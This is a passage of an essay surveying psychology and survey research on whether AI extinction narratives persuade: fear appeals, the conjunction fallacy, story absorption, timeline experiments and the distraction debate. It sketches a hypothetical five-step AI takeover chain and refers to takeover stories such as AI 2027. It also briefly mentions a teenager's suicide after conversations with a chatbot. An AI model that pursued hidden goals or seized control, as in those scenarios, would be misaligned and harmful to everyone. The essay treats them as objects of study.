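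*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) tried to settle the matter with stricter criteria. It included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behavior rather than stated intentions. Threat changed behavior only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31), as Witte's model predicts. But only six studies met the criteria, so this is thin evidence for a general rule.

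The largest of these meta-analyses found less to worry about. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 248 samples with 27,372 participants. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behavior in the intended direction by *d* = 0.29. A randomly chosen person who had seen the more frightening message would score higher than one who hadn't about 58% of the time. Some kinds of message did better than others:

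| Kind of fear appeal | Samples | *d* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes an efficacy statement | 92 | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| No efficacy statement | 154 | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Recommends a one-time action | 82 | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Recommends a repeated action | 166 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
| Stresses severity only | 125 | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 |
| Stresses susceptibility only | 20 | 0.43 | 0.08 to 0.79 |
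| Stresses both | 78 | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 |

Messages without an efficacy statement still worked, but only about half as well. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no category of fear appeal that backfired on average, though some appeals did in individual experiments. In one study that urged people with bulimia to seek help, the frightening message had a *d* of 1.40 when it said getting help was easy and −0.60 when it said getting help was hard. Each figure is based on only 22 people, so both are very imprecise.

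The table suggests some predictions, although its rows compare different experiments, and a campaign for a one-time action such as a vaccination differs from a campaign for daily exercise in many other ways. Asking people to sign a petition or vote should work better than asking them, as Shumer does, to spend an hour a day learning to use AI. Making an extinction story more gruesome should achieve little, because in the 21 samples that compared high with moderate fear, the difference was −0.05, with an interval that easily included zero. The threat in a doom narrative is already severe enough, but the narrative is weaker at convincing people that they are personally susceptible to it. A nearer date could help with this, since a 60-year-old has little reason to fear for their own life in 2100.

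*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) combined 158 comparisons of intentions and behavior and found an average effect of 0.31. Messages stating that the recommended action works had an effect of 0.35, against 0.18 for messages that didn't mention this. Telling people they could take the action made no detectable difference (0.29 with this message and 0.31 without it).

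If this finding carried over to AI, campaigners would do better to explain why a treaty could stop dangerous AI than to tell readers that writing to a politician is easy. It may not carry over, because health messages can leave out self-efficacy when most people already know how to use a condom or book a vaccination, but few people know how to bring about a treaty. The comparison also rests mostly on differences between studies, since only one study in the collection varied the two kinds of efficacy separately and measured intentions or behavior.

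The subject of the message may matter more than any of this. About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín examined concerned health. The average effect for the 11 comparisons on environmental or social topics was only 0.06, which would be too small for most campaigns to detect. Tannenbaum and colleagues, who also counted changes in attitude, put the effect for such topics at 0.24, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.45. Environmental and social topics are the most like AI, because a person who follows the advice gains little protection unless many others follow it too.

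Research on fear appeals is more informative about turning belief into action than about creating the belief. Smokers usually accept that smoking causes cancer, and antismoking advertisements try to get them to act on it, but much of a doom narrative's audience doesn't accept that AI could kill everyone.

### Detail and probability

Research on judgment addresses belief more directly. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a 31-year-old philosophy graduate who cared deeply about social justice. They asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% of respondents chose the feminist bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy. For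 any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge probability by how well a description fits what they know. In their example, people are told that Linda was concerned with social justice as a student. "Bank teller and feminist" then seems to fit her better than "bank teller", even though the added detail makes the claim less likely to be true.

The error also affects forecasts. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked two groups of professional analysts to estimate probabilities. One group considered a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union during the following year, and gave it 0.14% on average. The other considered a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break, and gave the combination 0.47%. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the whole sequence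 feel more likely.

A catastrophe story has the same structure. Suppose an AI story has these five steps:

1. A company builds an AI that can do its own research.
2. The AI has goals its makers didn't intend.
3. The company's tests fail to reveal them.
4. The AI gains control of factories and laboratories.
5. It uses them to kill everyone.

Suppose also that each step has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier steps have happened. Each step sounds likely. After two steps, the chance that the story is still on track is 64%, after three it is 51%, and after four it is 41%. For the whole story it is

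0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8^5 ≈ 0.33

or about 33%. A reader who remembers that every step seemed likely may come away thinking that the ending is likely too, when the story as a whole will probably not happen.

If a detailed story in which AI kills everyone had a 33% chance of coming true, and other routes to the same end added 12 percentage points, the claim "AI will kill everyone" would have a 45% chance. The story may still feel more likely than the claim, because the claim gives readers nothing to picture and no cause to connect with the ending.

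The same logic applies to dates. Extinction by 2030 may sound more pressing than extinction by 2100, but it can't be more probable, because anything that happens by 2030 will also have happened by 2100.

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they rate a detailed story as more likely than the general claim it falls under. A reader who raises their p(doom) after reading a detailed scenario hasn't necessarily done this. They may have started with a low estimate because they couldn't imagine how software could hurt anybody. If the story shows them a route they hadn't considered and still find credible on reflection, they have a good reason to raise their estimate. A survey that asks only for p(doom) before and after a story can't distinguish this kind of update from the fallacy.

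More detail doesn't always make a story more convincing. The invasion of Poland helped because it was an obvious cause of a diplomatic break. Arbitrary twists, like those Scott Alexander disliked in the Sable story, should do much less to make an ending feel likely. On this account, *AI 2027* benefits from a plot in which each event helps explain the next.

Asking for a count instead of a percentage can reduce the error. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, about men in a health survey, 65% of respondents committed the fallacy when they estimated percentages, but only 25% did when they estimated how many men out of 100 fitted each description. Thinking about numbers of people seems to make it easier to see that one group is part of the other. Some critics say that people given the Linda problem may take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who isn't a feminist", which would make their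 answer reasonable. That objection doesn't apply to the forecasters, since each group saw only one version.

Vivid examples can also distort judgments about everyday harms. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which is called the availability heuristic. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* cites the death of Adam Raine, a teenager whose suicide followed conversations with an AI chatbot, and notes that such a case may lead people to think these deaths are more common than they are. Extinction has no real examples, so the ones that come to mind are from films such as *The Terminator*. These may make the danger easier to imagine but harder to take seriously.

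### Absorption in a story

*The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), by the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock, uses "transportation" to mean being absorbed in a story, with one's attention, feelings and mental images all focused on it. Green and Brock proposed that transportation can make a story persuasive because absorbed readers raise fewer objections, come to care about the characters, and remember the events somewhat as if they had lived through them.

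In their main experiments, people read a story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed in the story were more likely to hold beliefs that fitted it, such as that psychiatric patients need closer supervision. They also marked fewer passages as ringing false. Telling readers that the story was fiction made little difference to its effect.

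If the theory is right, the Sable story and *AI 2027* will influence absorbed readers despite their authors' disclaimers. A video version should have less influence on viewers who leave after a few minutes, because they have had little time to become absorbed.

However, experimenters only partly control how absorbed readers become. Readers who already distrust psychiatric patients may find a story about a violent one more gripping, so their beliefs might cause their absorption. Experiments that randomly assign people to read a story or not avoid this problem. In a 2016 meta-analysis of such comparisons, Kurt Braddock and James Dillard found that stories had correlations of 0.17 with both beliefs and intentions, and 0.19 with attitudes. These correspond to *d* values of about 0.34 to 0.39, slightly larger than the average effect of fear appeals.

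A story may be more persuasive than no story but less persuasive than a good statistic. Mike Allen and Raymond Preiss compared stories with statistics in 1997 and found statistics slightly more persuasive. In a 2015 meta-analysis of 15 studies, Simon Zebregs and colleagues found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do. They suggested that beliefs and attitudes depend more on reasoning and intentions more on emotion.

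By analogy, a p(doom) figure should do more to change what people think about AI, and a story should do more to make them act. The analogy is loose because the statistics in these studies summarize real cases, such as the share of patients who developed a disease, while a p(doom) of 10% is one person's opinion, with no past AI extinctions to count. A survey of many experts is closer to a statistic, but it still summarizes opinions.

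### Death, growth and the self

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Philip Trippenbach and colleagues argue from three psychological effects that campaigners should stop trying to mobilize the public with warnings of extinction, because most people are ill-equipped to engage with them. They also suggest that people who work on AI safety misjudge how others will react, because they themselves are unusual in being able to think about such warnings and still act.

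Trippenbach and colleagues base their first argument on terror management theory, which holds that people cope with knowing they will die by clinging to their culture's worldview and their self-esteem. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about something harmless, such as watching television. All then rate an essay that praises their country and one that criticizes it. The theory predicts that those who wrote about death will favor the patriotic essay more strongly. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* will attract attention and then provoke people into dismissing it.

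For years the theory seemed well supported. A 2010 meta-analysis by Brian Burke and colleagues covered 277 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.35, or a *d* of about 0.75. Then *Many Labs 4* (2022), a large replication project, repeated a classic version of the essay experiment with 1,550 participants in 17 laboratories. It did not find the effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised on the design. Defenders of the theory replied that the effect reappeared when they left out laboratories that had recruited too few people. The dispute continues, but the effect, if it exists, is probably much smaller than the early literature suggested.

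Another weakness in the inference to AI is that preferring a patriotic essay after thinking about death is very different from rejecting a warning because it mentions death. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested something much closer to the campaigners' question, because 89 of their 248 samples had received a message that used the word "death". They found no support for any of terror management theory's several predictions about when such messages should do better or worse.

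The figures give the campaigners some weak support. On the day people saw them, messages that mentioned death had an average effect of 0.16, against 0.34 for messages that didn't. But the confidence intervals overlap slightly, and when researchers measured the outcome more than two weeks later, the messages that mentioned death had an effect of 0.35. Talk of death may weaken a message's immediate effect, but there is little sign that it makes the message useless. These messages were about an individual's death. Terror management theory might predict a stronger reaction to extinction, which would also take away the comfort people find in leaving something behind.

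The second argument in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* is that exponential growth bias makes *AI 2027* feel unrealistic, because the scenario's plot depends on AI speeding up AI research. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate anything that grows by a constant percentage. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every month reaches 2 after a month and 4,096 after a year, but someone who assumes that it will keep adding 1 a month expects only 13. The paper cites evidence that even educated people who know about the bias still show it.

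People do tend to underestimate exponential growth, but how this bias affects readers is less clear. It should lead them to expect powerful AI later than it would arrive if growth continued, but they could still expect it to be dangerous. Readers of *AI 2027* also don't have to do the calculation, because the scenario states what happens each month. Studies of how people extrapolate curves can't show whether readers trust that timeline. The bias should matter less for a book that gives no date, like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

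The third argument relies on the self-reference effect, the finding that people remember information better when they connect it with themselves. In the original experiments, participants remembered an adjective better if they had considered whether it described them. Trippenbach and colleagues reason that nobody has experienced an AI takeover, whereas everyone can imagine losing a job and most parents have feared for a child. This makes sense as advice about holding people's attention, but the experiments measured memory, and people can remember a message without believing it.

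All three arguments predict that everyday harms will engage people more than extinction, and that prediction could be true even if all three explanations are wrong. Trippenbach and colleagues also ran a message test in which extinction ranked last, but a ranking can't show whether the cause was fear of death, poor intuition about growth or lack of personal relevance.

### Where the predictions conflict

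A nearer date should make a threat feel more personal, and it should also make the forecast harder to believe. Suppose a reader gives extinction by 2030 a 5% chance and extinction by 2060 a 20% chance. Suppose too that, if they were certain of it, the 2030 catastrophe would worry them 9 out of 10 and the 2060 one only 3 out of 10. Multiplying each chance by the worry gives

2030: 0.05 × 9 = 0.45

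2060: 0.20 × 3 = 0.60

so this reader should worry more about the later date. If they gave the 2030 catastrophe a 10% chance, its score would be 0.90 and the earlier date would win. The two are equal when the 2030 chance is about 6.7%. These numbers are invented, and real worry is unlikely to follow such a tidy formula, but they show why theory alone can't determine the best date. The answer depends on how much credibility the earlier date costs, which will vary with the audience. Someone who already expects powerful AI soon loses little credence when the date moves forward, so near dates may work best on people who are already half convinced.

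A near deadline can also make a remedy seem less effective. A treaty that might take ten years to negotiate offers little hope to someone who expects extinction in four. This reader has more to fear and less reason to think that anything can be done. If Witte's model is right, that combination is the most likely to produce denial. Describing the AI as more powerful has a similar effect. An AI that can outwit every government is more frightening, but any response has to come before anyone builds it.

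Detail creates a conflict between persuading people and informing them. A well-constructed story may leave readers more convinced that AI will kill everyone, even though each added step makes that particular sequence of events less likely. An author can reduce the problem by giving one probability for the whole story and another for the general danger. But the research on absorption suggests that the readers most affected by the story will be the least inclined to compare the two.

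The theories disagree most about whether messages should mention extinction. Fear appeal research suggests keeping the threat and adding a response that people believe would work. Trippenbach and colleagues would leave extinction out and talk about jobs and children. The average results for fear appeals favor keeping it, since frightening messages rarely backfire and mentioning death doesn't appear to make them ineffective. But those averages come mostly from studies of dangers that the audience already believed in and could do something about, whereas many people don't believe AI will cause extinction and couldn't do anything to prevent it.

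## Experiments that change the date of the danger

To find out whether urgency or credibility matters more, researchers have to change the year of a predicted danger and keep the rest of the message the same. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang did this in March 2024 with 2,440 US adults. The danger they described was widespread job loss, not extinction, so the results apply to doom narratives only by analogy. But unlike a comparison of *AI 2027* with other catastrophe stories, their experiment isolates the effect of the date.

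### One forecast with three dates

Menon and Zhang randomly assigned people to one of three short texts or to a control group that received no timeline. In each text, experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The texts dated this "transformative AI" to 2026, 2030 or 2060, then about two, six or thirty-six years away.

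Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for policies such as a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, working or not), limits on automation, and public money for retraining workers.

The table draws on two 2025 pieces from UC Merced, where Menon teaches. *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* reprints the abstract of their article in *The Journal of Politics*, and *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* gives a longer account.

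| Outcome | Effect of a nearer date | Effect of reading any of the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about job loss | No general increase | Modest increase |
| Expected date of job losses | No meaningful change | Somewhat sooner |
| Support for a universal basic income | No general increase | None |
| Support for limiting automation | No general increase | None |
| Support for funding retraining | No general increase | None |

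Only the comparison between dates tests the effect of timing. The increase in concern among all readers is harder to interpret, because they had also just seen a list of threatened professions and learned that experts expected trouble. The same text without a year might have worried them just as much.

Neither the date nor the warning changed what people wanted the government to do. Zhang had found something similar in three earlier experiments, described in *No Rage Against Machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019). Making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers or reduce their opposition to globalization. People can worry about losing their jobs and still doubt that a basic income would help, or oppose one for reasons unrelated to AI.

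### Was 2060 more alarming than 2026?

According to UC Merced, only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggested that readers may have found it more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* made the stronger claim that the 2060 forecast caused more worry than the 2026 one.

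The significant result means that the 2060 group worried more than the control group, by more than chance would easily explain. It doesn't show that the 2060 text was more alarming than the 2026 text. To find that out, we need to compare those two groups directly, because one can differ significantly from the control group and the other not, even when the two hardly differ from each other.

The size of the study shows how easily this could happen. If the four groups were equal, each had about 610 people. The standard error of a difference between two groups, which measures how much it would vary by chance from one experiment to the next, is then

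√(1/610 + 1/610) ≈ 0.057

standard deviations. By the usual convention, a difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 times as large as this, or about 0.11. Suppose the 2060 text raised worry by 0.13 and the 2026 text raised it by 0.07. (These figures are invented.) Only the 2060 text would pass, but the two would differ by just 0.06, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time even if the dates had identical effects.

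Even if all three texts raised worry by the same 0.10, only one of the effects would reach significance in about a quarter of experiments this size, and it could be any of the three. So the result for 2060 is weak evidence that a later date raises worry more.

It is also possible that a nearer date works slightly better and that Menon and Zhang missed it. An experiment of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about

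(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.057 ≈ 0.16

standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. If moving the date had made as much difference as the average fear appeal does (0.29), they would almost certainly have noticed. If it had made a difference of only 0.06, which is the average that Bigsby and Albarracín found for messages on environmental and social topics, they would have found a significant result less than a fifth of the time.

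This may explain an apparent contradiction in the university's account, which also states that shorter timelines made people "slightly more anxious" about losing their jobs. Both statements could be true if the 2026 and 2030 texts raised worry by an amount too small to distinguish from chance. The abstract, which is the better guide, reports no general increase in concern from shorter timelines.

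### Credibility against urgency

Menon and Zhang's explanation for the 2060 result is still plausible, because a later date can gain more in credibility than it loses in urgency. To take invented numbers for this experiment, suppose readers give the 2026 forecast a 10% chance and would worry 1.0 if they fully believed it, but give the 2060 forecast a 50% chance and would worry only 0.4. Multiplying chance by worry, as before, gives

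2026: 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.10

2060: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20

so the distant forecast would cause twice as much worry.

If this explanation is right, near dates should work best on people who already expect powerful AI soon. Researchers could test that by measuring people's expectations before showing them a forecast. They could also keep the date fixed and attribute the forecast to experts with better or worse track records. Menon and Zhang did neither, and they list the credibility of expert forecasts among the things they didn't test.

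The credibility explanation fits poorly with the question participants were asked, which, according to ScienceBlog, was about job loss within the next decade. If that is right, a reader who believed that transformative AI would arrive in 2060 should have felt safer about the next ten years. The 2060 text might then have raised worry because it got people thinking about automation, whether or not they believed its date.

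### What the public already expected

Whether 2026 sounded absurd in March 2024 depends on what people expected before they read the text. Surveys give very different answers.

Some of the shortest public timelines come from surveys by the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies attitudes to AI and other nonhuman minds. *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports that in 2023 the median American expected artificial general intelligence in two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five. *AIMS Survey 2024* also reports that the public expected sentient AI, general intelligence and superintelligence in two to five years. If we take these answers at face value, a forecast of transformative AI by 2026 should not have surprised many people.

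The Sentience Institute did not define "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) or "human-level AI" for respondents. The terms usually mean much the same thing, yet respondents expected them three years apart. Some may have thought that ChatGPT was already close to general intelligence. They could expect AGI by 2025 and still find it unbelievable that AI would replace teachers and nurses by 2026.

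Swedes, who could say that a development would never happen, were far more skeptical. In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) surveyed 1,026 adults between June and October 2024. They first asked whether AI would lead to each development, then asked those who said yes when they expected it.

| Development | Within 10 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57.3% | 25.3% | 17.4% |
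| A very large rise in unemployment | 27.8% | 13.1% | 59.1% |
| Machines that do all jobs as well as people | 13.1% | 15.2% | 71.6% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 9.5% | 24.5% | 66.1% |

Only a quarter of the people invited took part, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. Even so, two-thirds of them thought AI would never escape human control. Changing the year in a doom narrative may have little effect on these people, because they would first have to believe that AI can escape human control.

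About 68% of Swedes who expected mass unemployment thought it would come within ten years, compared with about 28% of those who expected uncontrollable superintelligence. A warning of mass unemployment within ten years therefore fits what many worried people already think. A warning that humanity will lose control by then contradicts the view of most people who expect that to happen eventually. This suggests that a near date would reduce credibility more in a story about extinction than in one about jobs.

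Fors Connolly and colleagues also found that, among people who expected uncontrollable superintelligence, older people tended to give earlier dates for it and people who rated their own knowledge of AI highly tended to give later ones. Both relationships were weak, with correlations of −0.19 and 0.14. Education and gender made no significant difference. Campaigners choosing an audience for a story set in 2030 would get little help from these results.

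More Swedes expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (33.9%) than expected machines that could do every job as well as people (28.4%). This suggests that many respondents did not see human-level AI as a step towards superintelligence, which it is in the plot of *AI 2027*. The answers are not strictly contradictory, because a machine could escape human control without being able to do every manual job.

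### How the question changes the date

Survey results differ partly because of the questions. Even AI researchers give very different timelines when asked in different ways.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the fall of 2023 and randomly assigned each to one of two formats for questions about timelines. In the fixed-year format, researchers gave the chance that something would happen within, for example, 10, 20 and 50 years. In the fixed-probability format, they gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%.

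Both formats measure the same beliefs. A researcher who thinks there is a 50% chance within twenty years should answer "50%" when given the year and "twenty years" when given the probability. But when Grace and colleagues asked when machines would outperform people at every task, the fixed-year answers implied a 50% chance after 34 years, or about 2057, while the fixed-probability answers implied 17 years, or about 2040. The gap went in the same direction in their 2016 and 2022 surveys, and they don't know which format is more accurate. Perhaps people asked for a year assume the event will happen and think only about when, while people asked for a probability also think about how it might not happen.

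The description of the event mattered even more. With both formats combined, the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116. Since occupations consist largely of tasks, the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues point out other differences that might have contributed. For example, the researchers considered several specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before they answered about all occupations. The 69-year gap is twice as long as the gap between the earliest and latest dates in Menon and Zhang's experiment.

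The Swedish question about machines doing all jobs resembles the occupation version, so it may have produced unusually late or skeptical answers.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) also used these two formats with the public in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, though not to ask about a catastrophe. In May 2024, they asked 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive and feel. With fixed years, the public's median answers were a 5% chance that such a system already existed, 30% by 2034 and 60% by 2100. With fixed probabilities, the public's median years were 2030 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2075 for 90%.

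When Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and compared the results, they found no significant difference between the formats, so the gap that Grace and colleagues found among AI researchers may not appear for every kind of question. The median answers look inconsistent because one half of the sample typically gave a 60% chance by 2100, while the other half typically put a 90% chance at 2075. But the medians for different questions may come from different people, so they can't be joined into a single forecast.

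Another problem with the fixed-probability format was that respondents couldn't answer "never". In a separate question, the median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI would never have subjective experience. Someone with that view can't correctly name a year by which the chance reaches 90%, because they think it will never exceed 75%. The survey still required a year, and Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made the answers too early.

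A headline that the public expects a given kind of AI by a given year may therefore reflect a survey that didn't let people say they doubted it. The same problem affects experiments that use expected dates as an outcome. If someone thinks AI will never take their job, any year they give for when it will is a poor measure of whether a message persuaded them.

### From job loss to extinction

No published experiment appears to have varied the date of an AI extinction while keeping the rest of the message the same. Menon and Zhang's experiment is the closest, but there are reasons to expect different results for extinction.

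A later date protects people from job loss more than it protects them from extinction. Someone who was 40 in 2024 will be 76 in 2060 and probably retired, so mass automation that year would cost them no wages. Extinction would kill them if they were still alive, and their children too. Moving the date from 2060 to 2030 should therefore change a person's own stake in job loss more than their stake in extinction, unless they are old enough to expect to die before 2060.

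Another possible explanation is that governments can respond to mass unemployment after it happens, by retraining workers or paying them an income, but can only prevent extinction beforehand. A voter who expects mass unemployment in 2060 can therefore reasonably leave the matter for later. But if a treaty to prevent extinction takes ten years to negotiate, someone who expects the danger in fifteen years has more reason to support starting now than someone who expects it in fifty.

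People probably find warnings of economic harm more credible than warnings of extinction, because they have lived through recessions and factory closures but have never seen a technology come close to killing everyone. It isn't clear which of the differences between the two kinds of warning would matter most.

A good test would use one catastrophe story with several dates. It would ask how likely readers found the story, as well as how much they worried and what they would support, so that researchers could separate credibility from urgency. It would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, each group would need about

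2 × (2.8 / 0.06)² ≈ 4,400

people. A control group and three dates would require more than 17,000, compared with the 10,800 people in Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments combined.

### Making a distant risk feel close

Giving a danger a nearer date is one way to reduce psychological distance. Three experiments, published in two papers in 2026, instead used AI to write about the future in personal terms. All three measured whether a danger that feels closer leads people to support policies against it, though none was about AI risk.

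*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a program that helps people write a story about their own life during an imagined event. Participants first answer questions about their circumstances. The program uses their answers to write an opening and plan how events might affect them, then suggests how to continue whenever they stop typing.

One experiment had 1,007 US adults, and those who used the program this way wrote about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. The other had 894 people, and the story was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life. In each experiment, one comparison group read a ready-made story on the same subject, and a second used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

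The table shows how much higher the people who wrote about the danger scored than each comparison group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome and comparison | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, against a ready-made story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, against a ready-made story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

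The program made both dangers feel closer by almost the same amount, but it changed policy attitudes much more for satellites. Making a danger feel closer is evidently not enough to greatly change what people support.

The table also gives a rough estimate of the ready-made stories' effect. For science funding, 0.80 minus 0.36 is 0.44, so reading the story made the issue feel considerably closer than unrelated writing did. For policy attitudes, the same subtraction gives −0.06, which is practically zero. Similarly, Menon and Zhang found that a short text made people more concerned but didn't change their policy preferences.

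Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about thirty times as much news coverage as satellite security over the previous two years. This explanation fits the results of the science experiment, where the program changed the attitudes of people who knew little about the subject but had almost no effect on the others. But the researchers also replaced two attitude questions with seven between the experiments, so the explanation is not certain. If it is right, personal stories about AI would most influence people who haven't thought much about the subject.

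The 14-month wait helped many participants imagine the effects of funding cuts, but others rejected it as unrealistic. Implausibility was also the most common complaint in the satellite experiment, where one person called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". That experiment nevertheless had the larger effect on attitudes, so a message can apparently persuade people on average even when a noticeable minority find it far-fetched.

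Others became so involved in their own situation that they stopped thinking about the policy. In the science experiment, about 13% of the substantive comments on what went wrong were of this kind. A doom narrative about one family could have the same weakness if it never explains what a government might do to save them.

Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, tested an even more personal approach on American parents. Some parents read an AI-generated letter about climate change, written as if by their own child in 2050. Others read a letter from a stranger in 2050, and a control group read a factual report. All three texts described one future in which society acted on climate change and one in which it didn't.

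Among the 1,654 parents in the main analysis, neither letter had a detectable effect on support for climate policy. On a seven-point scale, the child's letter changed support by −0.05 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.14. Participants also received a 50-cent bonus that they could donate to a tree-planting charity. Readers of the child's letter were 4 percentage points more likely to donate than the control group, but the interval ran from −2 to 10, so the letter could have had no effect or a fairly useful one.

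This analysis left out parents who hadn't read about both futures. If the three groups began at equal sizes, the analysis kept about 82% of the control group but only 59% of those assigned the child's letter. The remaining groups may therefore have differed in patience or interest, which would weaken the benefit of random assignment. The parents who finished a letter may also have been the most receptive, which would make the lack of an effect on policy support more striking.

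The letters made parents feel more empathy for people living in 2050 but barely changed the two measures of psychological distance, which were whether parents thought climate change would mostly affect strangers and how uncertain its effects seemed to them. Parents probably already knew that their children would be alive in 2050, and reading a letter in a child's voice didn't make them more certain about what the climate would be like.

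The letters also made the good future seem less likely than the factual report did. On a seven-point scale, the stranger's letter lowered its perceived likelihood by 0.42 points and the child's letter by 0.30. Powdthavee and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so another experiment would need to confirm the result. Parents who thought the good future more likely also tended to support climate policy more, so a loss of hope may have canceled out any effect of the extra empathy.

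## Experiments that expose people to AI catastrophe stories

Menon and Zhang varied the date given for a danger without mentioning extinction. Other researchers have given people texts about an AI catastrophe and measured how their opinions changed, but without varying the date. Their results are mainly evidence about whether extinction is a stronger or weaker message than everyday harm. The largest of these studies tested the distraction hypothesis.

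### What critics mean by distraction

In June 2023, a month after the extinction statement, *Nature*'s editors urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They compared warnings of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand, and argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. That year, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two critics of the AI industry, argued in *Scientific American* that people should focus on real harm instead of "end-of-humanity hype".

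Lennard (2026) repeated the complaint in September 2026, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX joined calls to slow AI development. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, she called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centers and AI in classrooms was growing as the executives spoke.

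These critics make three claims. The first is that readers might worry less about biased hiring software after reading about extinction. The second is that newspapers and legislators might give extinction the time they would otherwise have given to biased software. The third, which is closest to Lennard's point, is that executives might bring up extinction to avoid questions about their own companies, whether or not they believe what they say. A survey experiment can test only the first claim.

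Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, criticized the *Nature* editorial on different grounds. Price, a philosopher, argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less probable it must be before we can safely ignore it. As a rough benchmark he takes commercial aviation, with about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year. That comes to

3 / (100,000 × 365) ≈ 1 in 12 million

per flight, which he rounds to one in 10 million. He treats this as a crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from a technology that could end the species, and the probabilities that AI researchers give are far higher.

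Price sees no reason to choose between the two kinds of risk and thinks good regulation has to deal with both. But his principle also matters if people do have to choose. If extinction warnings drew some attention away from biased software, that would be a loss only if biased software deserved the attention more. That depends on how likely extinction is, which an experiment on readers can't determine.

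### Do extinction headlines reduce other worries?

Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim about readers three times in 2024. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. The five headlines about extinction came from real news stories, but they used ChatGPT to rewrite the headlines shown to every group in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in content but not in tone.

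The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
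| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its *p*-value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance, so even if the headlines had no effect, about 3.5 of the tests (69 × 0.05) would have been significant by chance. The adjusted *p*-values account for this.

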